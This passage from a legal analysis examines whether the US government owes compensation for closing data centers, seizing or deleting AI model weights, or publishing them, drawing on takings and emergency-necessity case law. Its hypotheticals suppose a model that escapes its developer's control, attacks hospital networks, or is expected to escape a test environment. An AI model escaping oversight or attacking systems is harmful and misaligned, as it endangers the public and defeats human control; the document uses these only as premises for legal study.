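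A frontier AI model seems closer to a pesticide than to a raisin, at least if Congress has first decided that running one requires a license. *Valancourt* shows how such a requirement can fail, however. The duty to deposit books was sound while authors had to comply to obtain or keep their copyright. Congress later made copyright automatic but kept the duty, so authors gave up books and got nothing in return. A law that simply ordered every developer to send in its weights would have the same defect. Even a proper license would face some opposition because, as Musser notes, some scholars think the government cannot make a company give up property rights in its information as a condition of doing business.

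### Disclosing the weights to others

Publishing the weights would give the developer its strongest trade-secret argument, because it would permanently end their secrecy. The main authority is the First Circuit's 2002 decision in *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly*, in which each of the three judges wrote a separate opinion. Massachusetts had required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand by relative amount, and the state could publish the lists if doing so might reduce health risks.

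Judge Selya thought publication would be a total loss of the companies' property and therefore automatically a taking. Judge Torruella would have limited the total-loss rule to land, but he found a taking under the Penn Central test because publication would upset the companies' reasonable expectations and do them severe economic harm. Judge Lipez dissented, though he agreed with Torruella on the test (Holland & Knight, 2004). The companies won two to one, and the court blocked the law instead of awarding them money.

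If officials posted the weights on a public website, the developer would probably win under either Selya's or Torruella's view. The difference between the two views would matter if officials shared the weights with only a few people. A government worried about a dangerous model is unlikely to publish it, but it might well give the file to another AI company whose engineers could work out how to stop the model. If those engineers were bound to secrecy, the developer would struggle to argue total loss under Selya's approach, because the secret would survive. Under Torruella's approach, the developer could still argue that a direct competitor had studied its most valuable asset.

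Whether the government had promised secrecy would also matter, though less than it did in *Monsanto*. Monsanto gave the agency its data to get something in return. A developer whose weights officials seized made no such bargain, so it would be strange to say that it lost its right to secrecy because the government never promised to keep the weights secret.

A pending federal lawsuit may clarify how these rules apply to AI companies, although it concerns training data rather than weights. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing among other things that the law takes its trade secrets, both as an outright appropriation and as a regulatory taking.

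The first of those claims looks weak. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, points out that publishing a secret destroys it without transferring it to anyone, so the traditional rule about appropriation fits awkwardly. He also doubts that a general summary would reveal much that competitors could use, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already published such summaries.

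In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law. *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (PPC Land, 2026) reports that he accepted that datasets might be trade secrets, but xAI had argued mostly in hypotheticals and had not alleged that its own datasets or methods were distinctive. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard argument on November 18, 2026. It had not published a decision by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The trial court has paused its proceedings, but developers must still publish their summaries. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so even a win for xAI might leave the takings question undecided.

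A developer suing over its weights would avoid xAI's main difficulty because it could point to a particular file, show who had access to it and prove what it spent to keep others out. If the seizure law applied to models already trained, the developer might also borrow xAI's argument about timing. AB 2013 covers models released since January 2022, more than two years before it became law, and Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thinks this retroactive reach could strengthen xAI's claim.

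### Ordering every copy deleted

Deletion is the hardest act to classify. The developer loses the weights completely, but the government doesn't get them and the secret isn't disclosed to competitors.

Owners would cite the principle, which the *Monsanto* Court took from a wartime case about General Motors, that a taking depends on the owner's loss rather than the government's gain. The same passage treats destroying property, along with acquiring it, as one of the obvious ways to take it. If that is right, deleting the weights instead of keeping them should not by itself excuse the government from paying.

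The government would rely on *Horne*, where the majority accepted that a limit on growing raisins might cost a farmer as much as a seizure without being a physical taking. It could also cite *Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan* (2020), in which owners sued over a state ban on devices that make rifles fire faster. The Fourth Circuit found no automatic taking because the state had not required owners to hand the devices over to it or anyone else. The court also refused to apply the total-loss rule to movable property. A deletion order is similar because officials receive nothing, but it is harsher, since Maryland's owners could at least send their devices to another state.

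The developer might have to fall back on the Penn Central test, where much would depend on what it had left. If it still had its code and training data and was allowed to retrain, it could pay to rebuild the model, and a court might see a large expense rather than a total loss. If the order also prohibited retraining, the developer would have a much stronger case.

Regulators have already made companies delete models, though for a different reason. Since 2019 the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, has in several cases ordered companies that obtained data unlawfully to delete both the data and the algorithms they built with it. The first order was against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected Facebook users' data through a personality quiz. In 2021 Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, had to delete facial-recognition models trained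 on its users' pictures. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms derived from children's information it had collected without parental consent.

These orders show that an agency can compel deletion in practice, but they are poor precedents on whether the government must pay compensation. Everalbum and Weight Watchers settled, and Cambridge Analytica had gone bankrupt and did not contest its case, so none of the three challenged its order as a taking. The orders were also based on wrongdoing, and a company has a weak claim to compensation for a model it could not lawfully have built. Nobody has shown that the developer in the hypothetical case built its model unlawfully.

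### Seizures for law enforcement

The most serious obstacle to a takings claim over seized weights comes from cases about evidence. The Takings Clause requires payment for property taken "for public use", and the Federal Circuit has held that property seized to enforce the law is not taken for public use.

In the leading case, *AmeriSource Corp. v. United States* (2008), the Federal Circuit held that the government owed nothing to an innocent owner whose property became worthless while held as evidence. AmeriSource, a drug wholesaler, had supplied prescription drugs worth about $150,000 to a pharmacy that the government was investigating, and agents seized the drugs as evidence. AmeriSource was not accused of anything and asked for the drugs back while it could still sell them, but the government kept them until they expired. The court reasoned that the government had acted under its police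 power, and that the owner's innocence did not change the character of the government's action.

The same court applied that rule to a computer in *Kam-Almaz v. United States* (2012) and again rejected the takings claim. Customs officers had seized a businessman's laptop when he returned to the United States. Its hard drive failed while they had it, destroying software that he needed for his work and had not backed up.

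A seizure of weights could cause losses like those in both cases. A model loses value as competitors release better ones, so a developer that gets its file back after two years may find, like AmeriSource, that nobody wants it. A file can also be lost in custody, as the businessman's was. These precedents would matter more than most of the others in this section because any appeal over a federal seizure would go to the Federal Circuit, which must follow its own decisions but not those of the First, Fourth and D.C. Circuits.

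If agents seized the weights under a warrant, as evidence for a prosecution, the government would probably owe nothing. The hypothetical seizure is different because officials act under a safety statute, against a developer that nobody accuses of a crime. The government would argue that protecting public safety is the oldest use of the police power and that *AmeriSource* covers the seizure. The developer would answer that this argument would exempt too many seizures from compensation. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court described "public use" as extending exactly as far as the police power, so a seizure under that power should usually require payment. The Federal Circuit reads "public use" more narrowly when officials are enforcing the law, but it has not had to decide how far that reading extends beyond evidence, contraband and border searches.

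How officials handle the file afterward may determine whether seizing it was a taking. While they keep it sealed, they can say they took it only to prevent harm. Once an agency runs the model or shares it with a contractor, the government is using the property in the ordinary sense, and *AmeriSource* becomes much less persuasive.

Officials could avoid most of this risk by leaving the weights with the developer and forbidding it to run them. The AI Kill Switch Act takes roughly that approach, since it would require the developer to preserve the weights. The developer would then have a claim like that of the gold-mine owners, who kept their mines and recovered nothing. In the hypothetical case, officials have left the developer without a usable copy. Unless an emergency excuses the government, seizing the last usable copy is the act most likely to require compensation.

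## When does an emergency excuse the US government from paying?

The government usually owes nothing for property that officials destroy to stop an immediate disaster, if the danger is real and the destruction is necessary. That rule is old and fairly settled for buildings in the path of a fire, but courts disagree about how far it extends to other situations. In our hypothetical case, the excuse matters far more for the seizure of the weights than for the 30-day closure, because the closure would probably not be a taking even without an emergency.

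Government lawyers can draw on four doctrines, which courts often fail to distinguish. Public necessity covers property that officials destroy to avert an imminent disaster, and a related rule covers destruction in war. Some courts treat any use of the police power as a complete defense to a takings claim. The fourth doctrine holds that nobody has a right to use property in certain harmful ways, so the government takes nothing when it stops such a use.

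*Per Se Non-Takings*, a *Texas Law Review* article, separates this last doctrine from the emergency rules. A court applying the doctrine finds that the owner never had the right in question, while a court accepting an emergency defense agrees that the owner had the right but refuses payment for policy reasons.

### Public necessity

The classic cases involve city fires. In December 1849, as fire spread through San Francisco, the city's chief magistrate, John Geary, ordered men to blow up a house and store in its path. The owners sued Geary personally, partly for goods they could have saved if he had not destroyed the building. In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), the California Supreme Court ruled for Geary, reasoning that the building would have burned anyway.

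The US Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Bowditch v. Boston* (1879), after firefighters destroyed a building to stop a fire from spreading. The Court said that under the common law, which is made by judges, anyone could destroy property to stop a fire in a case of "actual necessity" and owe the owner nothing. The Court was interpreting Massachusetts law rather than the Takings Clause, but later courts have relied on *Bowditch* in takings cases.

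Excusing payment makes most sense when the property is about to be lost anyway. An owner whose house would have burned within the hour loses almost nothing when officials blow it up first, apart from any goods there was still time to remove. A data center's servers, by contrast, would have kept working if officials had left them alone, and the harm would have fallen on other people.

The Supreme Court had already set limits on necessity in *Mitchell v. Harmony* (1851). During the war with Mexico, an American officer forced a merchant named Harmony to take his wagons and goods along with the troops, and Harmony lost them. The Court upheld a verdict against the officer. To justify such a seizure, it required a danger that was "immediate and impending", or a need so urgent that there was no time to wait for the civil authorities.

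In *Mitchell*, the Court judged the danger by the facts as they appeared to the officer at the time, so a reasonable mistake would not make him personally liable. Officials facing a misbehaving AI model will often have to act on incomplete logs, and they could cite this part of the opinion if the danger turned out to be smaller than they thought.

But the Court also remarked that when an officer rightly takes property in an emergency, the government must fully compensate the owner. It later limited that remark to property the army had taken for its own use. An emergency therefore does little to excuse the government from paying for property it takes to use. Thomas, in *Evaluating Emergency Takings* (2021), calls these the easy cases for compensation and gives the example of a government taking over a motel to use as a hospital. An agency would probably have to pay, however grave the danger,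 if it seized a model's weights and ran them to work out a defense, or took over a neighboring data center to run its own systems.

The most useful modern precedent is *TrinCo Investment Co. v. United States* (2013). The Forest Service had burned private timberland to deprive a wildfire of fuel, destroying trees worth about $6.6 million. The owner said the wildfire would never have reached the trees. The trial court dismissed the suit on the ground of necessity, but the Federal Circuit revived it. The appeals court said the government must show "an actual emergency and an imminent danger", and its response must be actually necessary.

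Those requirements would probably govern a claim over a federal shutdown, since any appeal would go to the same court. They would also make it harder for the government to end the case early. When courts decide whether a safety rule is valid, they normally accept almost any reasonable explanation for it. Under *TrinCo*, the government would instead have to produce evidence of what the model was doing and why officials chose that response.

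Much of the argument would be about alternatives to closing the building. If the developer could have stopped the model from its own console in a minute, officials would struggle to show that closure was necessary. In our hypothetical case the developer has lost control of the model, which makes closure easier to justify. The government would still have to explain why it could not disconnect only the machines running that model.

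The government has a narrower argument if it acts mainly to protect the owner. In *National Board of Young Men's Christian Associations v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court found no taking where the owner was the particular intended beneficiary of the government's action. That reasoning might cover a shutdown to stop a model from wiping a cloud company's own servers, but it would not cover one to protect distant hospitals, even though the company would share in the general benefit.

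State constitutions can be more generous to owners. In *Brewer v. Alaska* (2014), the state burned vegetation around several homes to save them from a wildfire, and the homes survived. The Alaska Supreme Court nevertheless rejected the beneficiary test under the state constitution and refused to treat every valid use of the police power as a case of necessity.

### Destruction in war

Wartime cases go back almost to the country's founding. In 1777, as British troops approached Philadelphia, American forces moved 227 barrels of flour belonging to a man named Sparhawk, and the British captured them anyway. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court refused him compensation in 1788.

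The main modern precedent is *United States v. Caltex (Philippines), Inc.* (1952). Early in the Second World War, the US Army destroyed oil companies' terminals in Manila before Japanese troops could capture them. The government paid the companies for their fuel and vehicles but not for the terminals. The Supreme Court held that the companies had no right to payment for the terminals, because the Army had destroyed them to stop the enemy from using them. Two justices dissented, and Justice Douglas argued that the public should bear the loss when the government sacrifices someone's property for the common good.

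*Caltex* would be closest to an AI case if American forces wiped a data center's model weights because a foreign army was about to capture it. An ordinary cyberattack by a foreign state would be a weaker comparison. According to The New Republic, Judge Friedland of the Ninth Circuit has pointed out that the court in the flour case expressly relied on the existence of a war. Her colleagues have weakened that wartime limit by using the case to excuse damage by civilian police.

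### The police power

The government's best authority for a rule that does not require an imminent danger is *Miller v. Schoene* (1928). Virginia had ordered landowners to cut down red cedars because the trees could carry a fungus that damaged nearby apple orchards. The cedars were in no danger. The Supreme Court upheld the order without requiring payment for the trees, reasoning that the state had to choose between two kinds of property and could favor the orchards, which mattered more to its economy.

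A government could describe a shutdown in much the same way, as a choice between one data center and the hospitals its model might attack. It would not have to prove that an attack was minutes away. Thomas objects that *Miller* decided only whether the order was a valid regulation, and left open whether the state should pay. The objection is serious, although the Supreme Court has since cited *Miller* in takings cases, including *Penn Central*.

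Florida's courts have been less willing to let the state destroy healthy trees without paying. In *Department of Agriculture v. Mid-Florida Growers* (1988), officials destroyed healthy citrus trees because the trees might later have developed the disease canker. The Florida Supreme Court required payment, saying the destruction benefited the whole citrus industry rather than preventing a public harm. The dissenting chief justice thought stopping the disease plainly prevented a harm.

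The disagreement shows that distinguishing between preventing harm and providing a benefit is of little help. Closing a data center prevents harm to hospitals and also benefits everyone who uses them, so a judge could honestly describe it either way. A more useful question is whether the property itself was dangerous. The healthy trees seem more like the developer's harmless models than the one it cannot control.

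If the police power were a complete excuse, the government would also hardly ever have to pay, because, as Thomas points out, everything a government does is supposed to serve public health, safety or welfare. The regulatory takings cases would then make little sense.

### Limits already built into ownership

In *Lucas*, the beachfront case that established the total-loss rule, the Supreme Court made an exception for uses that property or nuisance law already prohibited. A nuisance is, roughly, an unreasonable interference with other people's use of their land or with a right the public shares. The *Lucas* majority gave the example of a nuclear plant that turns out to sit on an earthquake fault. The state could order the plant removed without paying the owner, even if the land had no other economic use.

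The nuclear example helps a government because the plant need not have caused an accident. The Court also accepted that new knowledge can make a previously acceptable use unlawful. If researchers found that a type of model reliably tries to break into other systems, its developer could not rely solely on the lack of earlier objections.

The Court said that a legislature cannot create the exception merely by declaring a use harmful, and that courts should consider whether similar owners may carry on the same activity. A government that closed one data center while allowing ten others to run similar models would therefore have to justify the difference. Nuisance law would also be hard to apply to model weights on a drive, since an inactive file does not interfere with anyone.

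Even where the exception applies, it should cover only the harmful use. A developer has no right to run a model that breaks into hospital networks, but it has a right to use the same chips for harmless models. The *Lucas* majority separately cited the fire cases and extended their reasoning to other grave threats to life and property, so a government could still invoke necessity if it could not practically stop just the dangerous model.

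An owner's innocence is not always a defense. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the state took a married couple's jointly owned car because the husband had used it with a prostitute. The wife had done nothing wrong, but the Supreme Court rejected her claim for compensation because the state had lawfully acquired the car through forfeiture. A colocation operator whose tenant ran a dangerous model could try to distinguish this case by pointing out that an emergency shutdown is not a forfeiture and that nobody had found the operator or the tenant guilty of an offense.

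### Homes and shops damaged by police

Recent arguments about emergencies have mostly concerned police who damage property while pursuing suspects. The Supreme Court has repeatedly declined to settle them. The most helpful discussion from the justices is Justice Sotomayor's (2024) statement in *Baker v. City of McKinney*, which Justice Gorsuch joined.

In 2023, the Fifth Circuit held that the Takings Clause requires no payment when destroying property is "objectively necessary" in an active emergency to prevent imminent harm to people. The case began in 2020, when police fired dozens of tear-gas grenades into Vicki Baker's Texas house, where an armed fugitive had hidden, and blew open its doors. They caused about $50,000 in damage, but everyone agreed that they had acted properly. The court reversed a jury award to Baker of nearly $60,000, though it refused to excuse every use of the police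 power from payment.

Justice Sotomayor agreed that the Supreme Court should not take the case yet, but she questioned whether the old precedents excused the government from paying. The building in *Bowditch* and the terminals in *Caltex* would have been lost anyway, whereas she called the damage to Baker's home "necessary, but not inevitable". A data-center owner could make the same argument about nearly any shutdown, since the property would otherwise have survived.

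Other federal appeals courts have rejected similar claims for different reasons. In *Lech v. Jackson* (2019), police nearly destroyed a family's home while trying to force out a shoplifter. The Tenth Circuit held in an unpublished decision that the damage was not a taking because the officers were exercising the police power. In *Slaybaugh v. Rutherford County* (2024), police fired about 35 tear-gas canisters into a house to arrest a murder suspect. The Sixth Circuit rejected the takings claim on a narrower ground, the old privilege of officers to enter property and use reasonable force to make a lawful arrest.

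In *Yawn v. Dorchester County* (2021), the Fourth Circuit refused to exempt every use of the police power from takings claims. A South Carolina county had sprayed insecticide against mosquitoes that might carry the Zika virus, and the spray killed a couple's bees. The owners still lost, because the county had neither intended nor foreseen the bees' deaths. That reasoning would not help a government that ordered a data center to shut down, because the purpose of the order would be to stop the machines.

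The Ninth Circuit joined the Fifth in *Pena v. City of Los Angeles* (Bennett and Friedland, 2025). A fugitive had thrown Carlos Pena out of his print shop and barricaded himself inside. After a thirteen-hour standoff, police fired dozens of tear-gas canisters into the shop, and Pena put the damage at more than $60,000. Judge Bennett held that the Takings Clause does not cover reasonable destruction necessary for public safety. Judge Friedland agreed with the result but would have relied on the privilege to search and arrest.

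The Seventh Circuit's rule is harsher on owners, as the case of Amy Hadley shows. Police in South Bend, Indiana, fired 30 tear-gas canisters into her home while looking for a fugitive who had never been there. They had wrongly traced his internet use to her address. Reason's *Police destroyed their homes and businesses* (2026) puts her losses at $16,000 or more. She recovered nothing under the Takings Clause because the Seventh Circuit excuses damage from the use of police power, even if the damage proves unnecessary.

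Officials could easily make a similar mistake with data centers. If they traced an attack to a site that was not running the model and closed the site, the owner would have no claim under the Seventh Circuit's approach. Under the necessity approach, the government would at least have to justify how it traced the attack and show why it could not have checked further.

The table applies each approach to a shutdown. The arrest privilege is the least useful to a government because officials stopping a model are usually not trying to arrest anyone.

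| Approach | Leading cases | Would it excuse a shutdown? |
|---|---|---|
| The police power is a complete excuse | *Lech*, *Hadley* | Yes, for almost any genuine safety order |
| Officials must show necessity | *Baker*, *Pena* | Yes, if a real danger made the shutdown necessary |
| Officers may use reasonable force to search or arrest | *Slaybaugh*, Friedland in *Pena* | Probably not |
| The owner must show intended or foreseeable damage | *Yawn* | No |

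Judges disagree about where the Federal Circuit stands. Bennett counts it among the courts that reject a blanket exception, because it said in 2006 that merely invoking the police power was not enough. Sotomayor groups it with the Seventh Circuit because of *AmeriSource*, a 2008 case about drugs seized as evidence. Both descriptions are partly right. *AmeriSource* matters most if officials seize the weights as evidence, but *TrinCo* seems the closer precedent for a closure or deletion under a safety statute.

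The Supreme Court seems unlikely to answer this question soon. On October 19, 2026, it refused to hear Pena's and Hadley's cases (*Order List*, 2026). The same day, it refused a case about Chicago's practice of taking cars over unpaid parking tickets. The city had sold one driver's car for $273 in scrap over about $524 in tickets, without crediting the money against his debt. Justice Sotomayor, again joined by Justice Gorsuch, expressed "serious concerns" about the Seventh Circuit's use of the police power to uphold this, but said the wider dispute would benefit from more lower-court decisions.

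Owners may do better under state law. In May 2026 the Fifth Circuit approved a state-law takings remedy for Baker after her federal claim had failed, according to Inverse Condemnation, a property-law blog. That route might help a data-center owner after a state or local shutdown, but not normally after a federal one, because state constitutions do not bind the federal government.

### Businesses closed in the pandemic

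The COVID-19 closures of 2020 are a better comparison for a precautionary shutdown than the police cases. Officials closed restaurants, gyms and offices without finding infection on the premises, and most owners kept their property and could reopen later.

In *Friends of Danny DeVito v. Wolf* (2020), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court rejected a takings claim by businesses that the governor had ordered to close. It relied on *Tahoe-Sierra*, the case about the 32-month building ban, and stressed that the loss was temporary and that the order protected lives. In *State v. Wilson* (2021), the New Mexico Supreme Court likewise held that closures and limits on the number of customers were reasonable health measures that did not require compensation.

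A Minnesota law promised payment when the government "commandeers" property in an emergency, and a restaurant owner argued that it covered the state's closure orders. In *Buzzell v. Walz* (2022), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that the law applied only if the government took exclusive control or possession of the property. The ruling is consistent with the older distinction between the coal mine that federal officials took over and the gold mines they only closed. Legislators who want owners to be paid for a shutdown should therefore say so explicitly.

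Some takings claims over pandemic measures have survived. In *Darby Development Co. v. United States* (2024), the Federal Circuit let landlords pursue a claim that a federal ban on evictions had physically taken their property by forcing them to keep nonpaying tenants. The ruling was preliminary and awarded no money, but it suggests that the court will not treat even a national emergency as a complete excuse for not paying.

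These cases would help a government defend a 30-day closure, mainly because the closures were temporary and left owners in possession of their property. They would be less useful if officials closed only one data center. Pandemic orders spread losses across whole industries, whereas a single operator could argue that it alone was bearing the losses from a measure meant to protect everyone.

### Three versions of the hypothetical case

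Suppose the model is attacking hospitals when officials order the data center offline. The government has a strong necessity defense, at least for the hours or days it needs to stop the attack. If the model might be on any of the servers, officials can probably justify shutting down the whole hall, including servers that run the developer's harmless models. They could also argue that the developer never had a right to run a model that attacks hospitals.

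The necessity defense weakens as the danger passes. If engineers find and isolate the model within five days but officials keep the site closed for the full 30, necessity might not excuse the other 25 days. The developer would probably still lose under the Penn Central test, because 25 days is only about 1.4 percent of the servers' remaining five-year life. In a closure of two or three years, the argument that the emergency had ended could be worth a great deal of money to the developer.

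The seizure is harder to excuse because it comes after the closure has stopped the attack. Officials would need to explain why they could not leave the file with the developer and prohibit running the model. They might have good evidence that an employee planned to restart it, or that thieves had access to the developer's storage. Without such evidence, the emergency would be a poor excuse for taking the last usable copy.

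In the second version, the model has done no harm, but government testers judge that it will probably escape within months. The owner would cite *Mitchell* and *TrinCo* to argue that a danger months away is not imminent. Officials would have time to hold a hearing, seek new powers or buy the weights.

The government could reasonably argue that its last chance to stop the model might come well before anyone was hurt, because Barnett and colleagues doubt that anyone could halt a system once it had spread to personal computers. Firefighters likewise clear a gap before the flames reach a building. But the fire in those cases was already burning, and a court might be reluctant to treat a forecast the same way. The government would need strong evidence, such as repeated escapes from a test environment, and a reason why it could not wait even a few weeks.

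If the necessity defense failed, the government could still invoke *Miller* or argue that running the model would be a nuisance. A high probability of serious harm would support both arguments, but a general belief that powerful models are dangerous would not. *Mid-Florida Growers* suggests that some courts would require payment for property that only might have become harmful.

In the third version, officials halt a site as a precaution, although nothing has gone wrong there. A similar model may have misbehaved elsewhere, or a new law may have paused all training while regulators write safety rules. The necessity and nuisance defenses would not help the government much, so the ordinary takings tests would apply. Under those tests, the government would probably win a case over the 30-day closure and lose one over the seizure.

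| Version | Strength of the emergency excuse | 30-day closure | Seizure of the last copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is attacking hospitals | Strong until the attack stops | Very probably no payment | Payment likely, unless the developer could not safely keep the file |
| Testers expect an escape within months | Uncertain, and dependent on the evidence | Probably no payment | Payment likely |
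| Nothing has gone wrong at the site | Weak | Probably no payment | Payment very likely |

These predictions concern a federal order under a safety statute. If a court adopted the Seventh Circuit's approach, the government might owe nothing in any of the six situations.

### Should the public pay for its own rescue?

The main objection to all these excuses is that the public should share the cost of protecting itself. Justice Sotomayor pointed out that if the city had demolished Baker's home to build a park, it would have had to pay her. It is difficult to see why she should bear the whole cost when the public benefit is safety. The text of the Takings Clause contains no exception for emergencies, and Ely, Mahoney and Saxer (2026) argue in *Brief as Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioners* that history does not support one for law enforcement.

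Judge Bennett disagrees about the history, concluding that when Americans adopted the Takings Clause, they did not expect it to cover necessary destruction for public safety. The old fire cases give him some support, but they concerned property that was about to burn, and in several of them the court decided only whether an official was personally liable. They are therefore weak support for denying payment to owners whose property would have survived.

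A better reply is that some owners are responsible for the danger. A developer earns money from its models and chooses how carefully to test them. If taxpayers had to compensate it whenever officials stopped a model from attacking hospitals, it would keep the profits from taking risks and pass part of the cost to the public. This is a persuasive reason not to compensate the developer for the loss of its dangerous model. It is no reason to deny compensation to a neighboring data center that officials close by mistake, and only a weak reason to deny it to a colocation operator that had no way of knowing what its tenant was running.

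Another reply is that legislatures can choose to compensate innocent owners even when the Constitution doesn't require it, as Bennett noted of states and cities. But Los Angeles never answered Pena's requests for payment, and the Institute for Justice's *Public Benefit Private Burden* (2026) reports that governments often refuse to compensate owners for police damage even when they could easily afford to. The institute's lawyers represented Pena, so it is not neutral, but his experience fits its findings. Private insurance may not cover the loss either, since homeowners' policies generally exclude damage caused by the government, and Pena's business insurer also refused to pay.

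Some people also worry that officials would hesitate to act if the government had to pay for the damage each time. Thomas Tiderington, a longtime police chief, argued the opposite in a brief supporting Pena, according to The New Republic. He thought officers would find it harder to do their jobs if they knew that innocent neighbors would have to pay for the damage. An official deciding whether to shut down a shared data center might likewise find it harder to act if its other tenants had to cover their own losses.

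## If payment is owed, how much is it and who pays?

If a court finds a taking, the federal government owes the owner the property's market value, or a fair rent if the taking was temporary. It rarely owes the profit the owner expected to make. For our hypothetical 30-day closure, a fair rent would probably be tens of millions of dollars, and the Treasury would normally pay it rather than the agency that ordered the closure. Customers who lost service would usually receive no compensation.

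### Rent, and sometimes the business too

When the government keeps property permanently, it owes market value, the price a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller on the day of the taking. When it gives the property back, courts usually award a fair rent. The leading case on temporary takings is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949).

In November 1942 the Army took over a family-owned laundry in Omaha, Nebraska, to wash clothes for its personnel, and kept most of the 180 employees. The company had no other plant, so it stopped serving its regular customers until the Army left in March 1946. A jury awarded rent of $70,000 a year, plus $45,776.03 for damage beyond ordinary wear and tear.

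The Court rejected the company's argument that the government should instead pay for the property's loss in value during the occupation. Everyone had known that the occupation was temporary, so the right measure was the rent a tenant would have paid. The company's method could also leave an owner with no compensation, because a building may be worth just as much when the government returns it. AI servers, unlike buildings, reliably lose value, but a fair rent already allows for that. The Omaha jury's figure covered normal depreciation as well as taxes, insurance and a return on the company's physical assets.

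Courts generally don't compensate a company for lost profits when the government takes its building. They reason that the company can usually open somewhere else and keep its customers, so the government has taken the building and not the business. A company that can't find new premises bears that loss itself. *Kimball Laundry* described losses peculiar to one owner as part of "the burden of common citizenship".

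The justices made an exception for the laundry, by five votes to four. The company could not sensibly have opened a second plant when the Army might return the first at any time, so the government had in effect taken its customer relationships too. The government therefore had to pay what a buyer would have given for their temporary use. Justice Douglas dissented, arguing that the Army was washing soldiers' clothes and had no use for the company's customers. The majority thought this irrelevant because compensation depends on what the owner lost.

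This exception would help a developer only if the order left it with nowhere to operate. A developer with three other data centers could move its customers to them, and would probably have to absorb the cost. If officials occupied a developer's only site and nobody had enough spare chips to rent to it for a month, it would be in much the same position as the laundry. Even then, it would need solid evidence that a buyer would have paid for its customer base, not just a list of lost sales. The award could not exceed the value of controlling that base for 30 days.

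In Kimball, too, the government had taken possession. Courts have been less consistent in measuring temporary regulatory takings, although they often use rental value.

### Pricing the 30-day closure

Companies already rent out AI chips by the hour, which gives courts a market to look at. For a data center, the fair rent would be roughly:

**Chips × hours × hourly rent per chip × share of hours the owner could have rented out − costs saved by the closure**

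Suppose each chip in our 100-megawatt site needs two kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking. The site then holds 50,000 chips, which could run for 36 million chip-hours in 30 days. The developer's main saving during a shutdown is electricity, which the usual hourly rent for a chip includes. At full load the site would use 72,000 megawatt-hours in the month, costing about $5 million at $70 per megawatt-hour. The developer would still have to pay for staff, insurance and rent on the building.

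The rents in the table are assumptions chosen to show the method. A court would want to see actual leases of similar chips, signed at about the time of the order.

| | Rent per chip-hour | Share of hours rented | Gross rent | Electricity saved | Net rent owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $1.50 | 70% | $38 million | $4 million | $34 million |
| Middle | $2.50 | 85% | $77 million | $4 million | $72 million |
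| High | $4.00 | 100% | $144 million | $5 million | $139 million |

(These sums are much larger than the $10 million a month in the earlier comparison of profit and value, which used round numbers only to show how percentages can mislead.)

The lawyers would argue mostly about the hourly price per chip. At full occupancy, each extra ten cents adds $3.6 million. The developer would point to the prices that small customers pay for a few chips at short notice. The government would answer that nobody rents 50,000 chips for a month at that rate, and that the right comparison is a bulk lease. The government's argument seems stronger, because the test in the laundry case is a realistic bargain with a tenant who wants the whole property.

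A court could check the result against the owner's costs. If the servers cost $2 billion and last five years, they lose about $33 million of value a month, and a 10 percent annual return on the investment adds about $17 million. If the developer also pays $15 million a month for the building, the total is $65 million, close to the middle row.

The lease would determine how the parties divide the money. If the developer must keep paying the operator during the closure, the developer bears the whole $72 million loss in the middle row. If the lease excuses the developer from paying, its loss falls to $57 million and the operator loses the other $15 million. The government should owe the same total either way, provided it has taken property from both.

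If officials occupy the building for 30 days of a lease that has years to run, a developer that has to remove its servers for that month could ask for more than the bare rent. In a wartime case about a warehouse that General Motors leased, the tenant had to clear out its goods while remaining responsible for the rest of the lease. The Supreme Court said moving costs could count as evidence of what such a short occupation was worth. They do not count when the government takes the whole of the remaining lease.

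The award would still exclude several real losses, such as the value of a delayed training run, penalties owed to customers and lost sales to customers who never came back. But a successful owner would get interest, and federal law lets owners who win inverse condemnation cases recover reasonable legal and appraisal fees. An emergency might also shorten the period for which payment is owed. If necessity excused the first five days, the middle figure would fall from $72 million to about $60 million.

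### What are secret weights worth?

If officials seized the last copy of the weights and kept it, the government would owe its market value rather than rent. But leading developers rarely sell the weights of their best models, so there is no market price. For property that is seldom sold, the Supreme Court in *Kimball Laundry* allowed other evidence of value, including what the property is worth to its owner as a guide to what a buyer might have paid.

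The developer would probably start with what the model cost to make. Suppose the final training run cost $300 million and the earlier experiments cost another $700 million. If the developer still has its code, data and research notes, it could rebuild the model for roughly $300 million. But a buyer might not have paid either that amount or the full $1 billion. For example, the model may be worth very little a month after a competitor releases a better one.

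Expected income is better evidence of the weights' value, but it depends on guesses about the future. If the weights would have earned $40 million in the next month, after all other costs, and 10 percent less each month after that, they would have earned $400 million in total. If earnings fell by 20 percent a month, the total would be only $200 million. A court would also have to avoid compensating the developer twice for lost business, since a price based on the model's future sales already includes most of it.

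The government's best argument for paying less would be that the model was already dangerous before it was seized, for example because it was breaking into hospitals. Courts normally ignore a fall in value caused by the taking itself, so officials could not argue that their own order had made the model worthless. An informed buyer would have paid much less for a model that it could not safely run, and perhaps nothing. The developer might reply that a buyer could have repaired the model or learned from it, which would support some value but probably not the price of a working product.

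So the seizure might lead to only a small award, even though it is the act most likely to be a taking. The award would be much larger if officials also took the weights of the developer's harmless models, because customers were already paying to use those.

If officials took only a copy of the file, the developer's loss would be the drop in the secret's value. That could be close to zero if the developer kept selling access and the copy never leaked. The award would not increase even if the file were extremely valuable to the government or a foreign intelligence service.

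### Customers who lose their service

A hospital or software company that relied on the model would usually recover nothing from the government, however large its loss, because of the Supreme Court's decision in *Omnia Commercial Company, Inc., v. United States* (1923).

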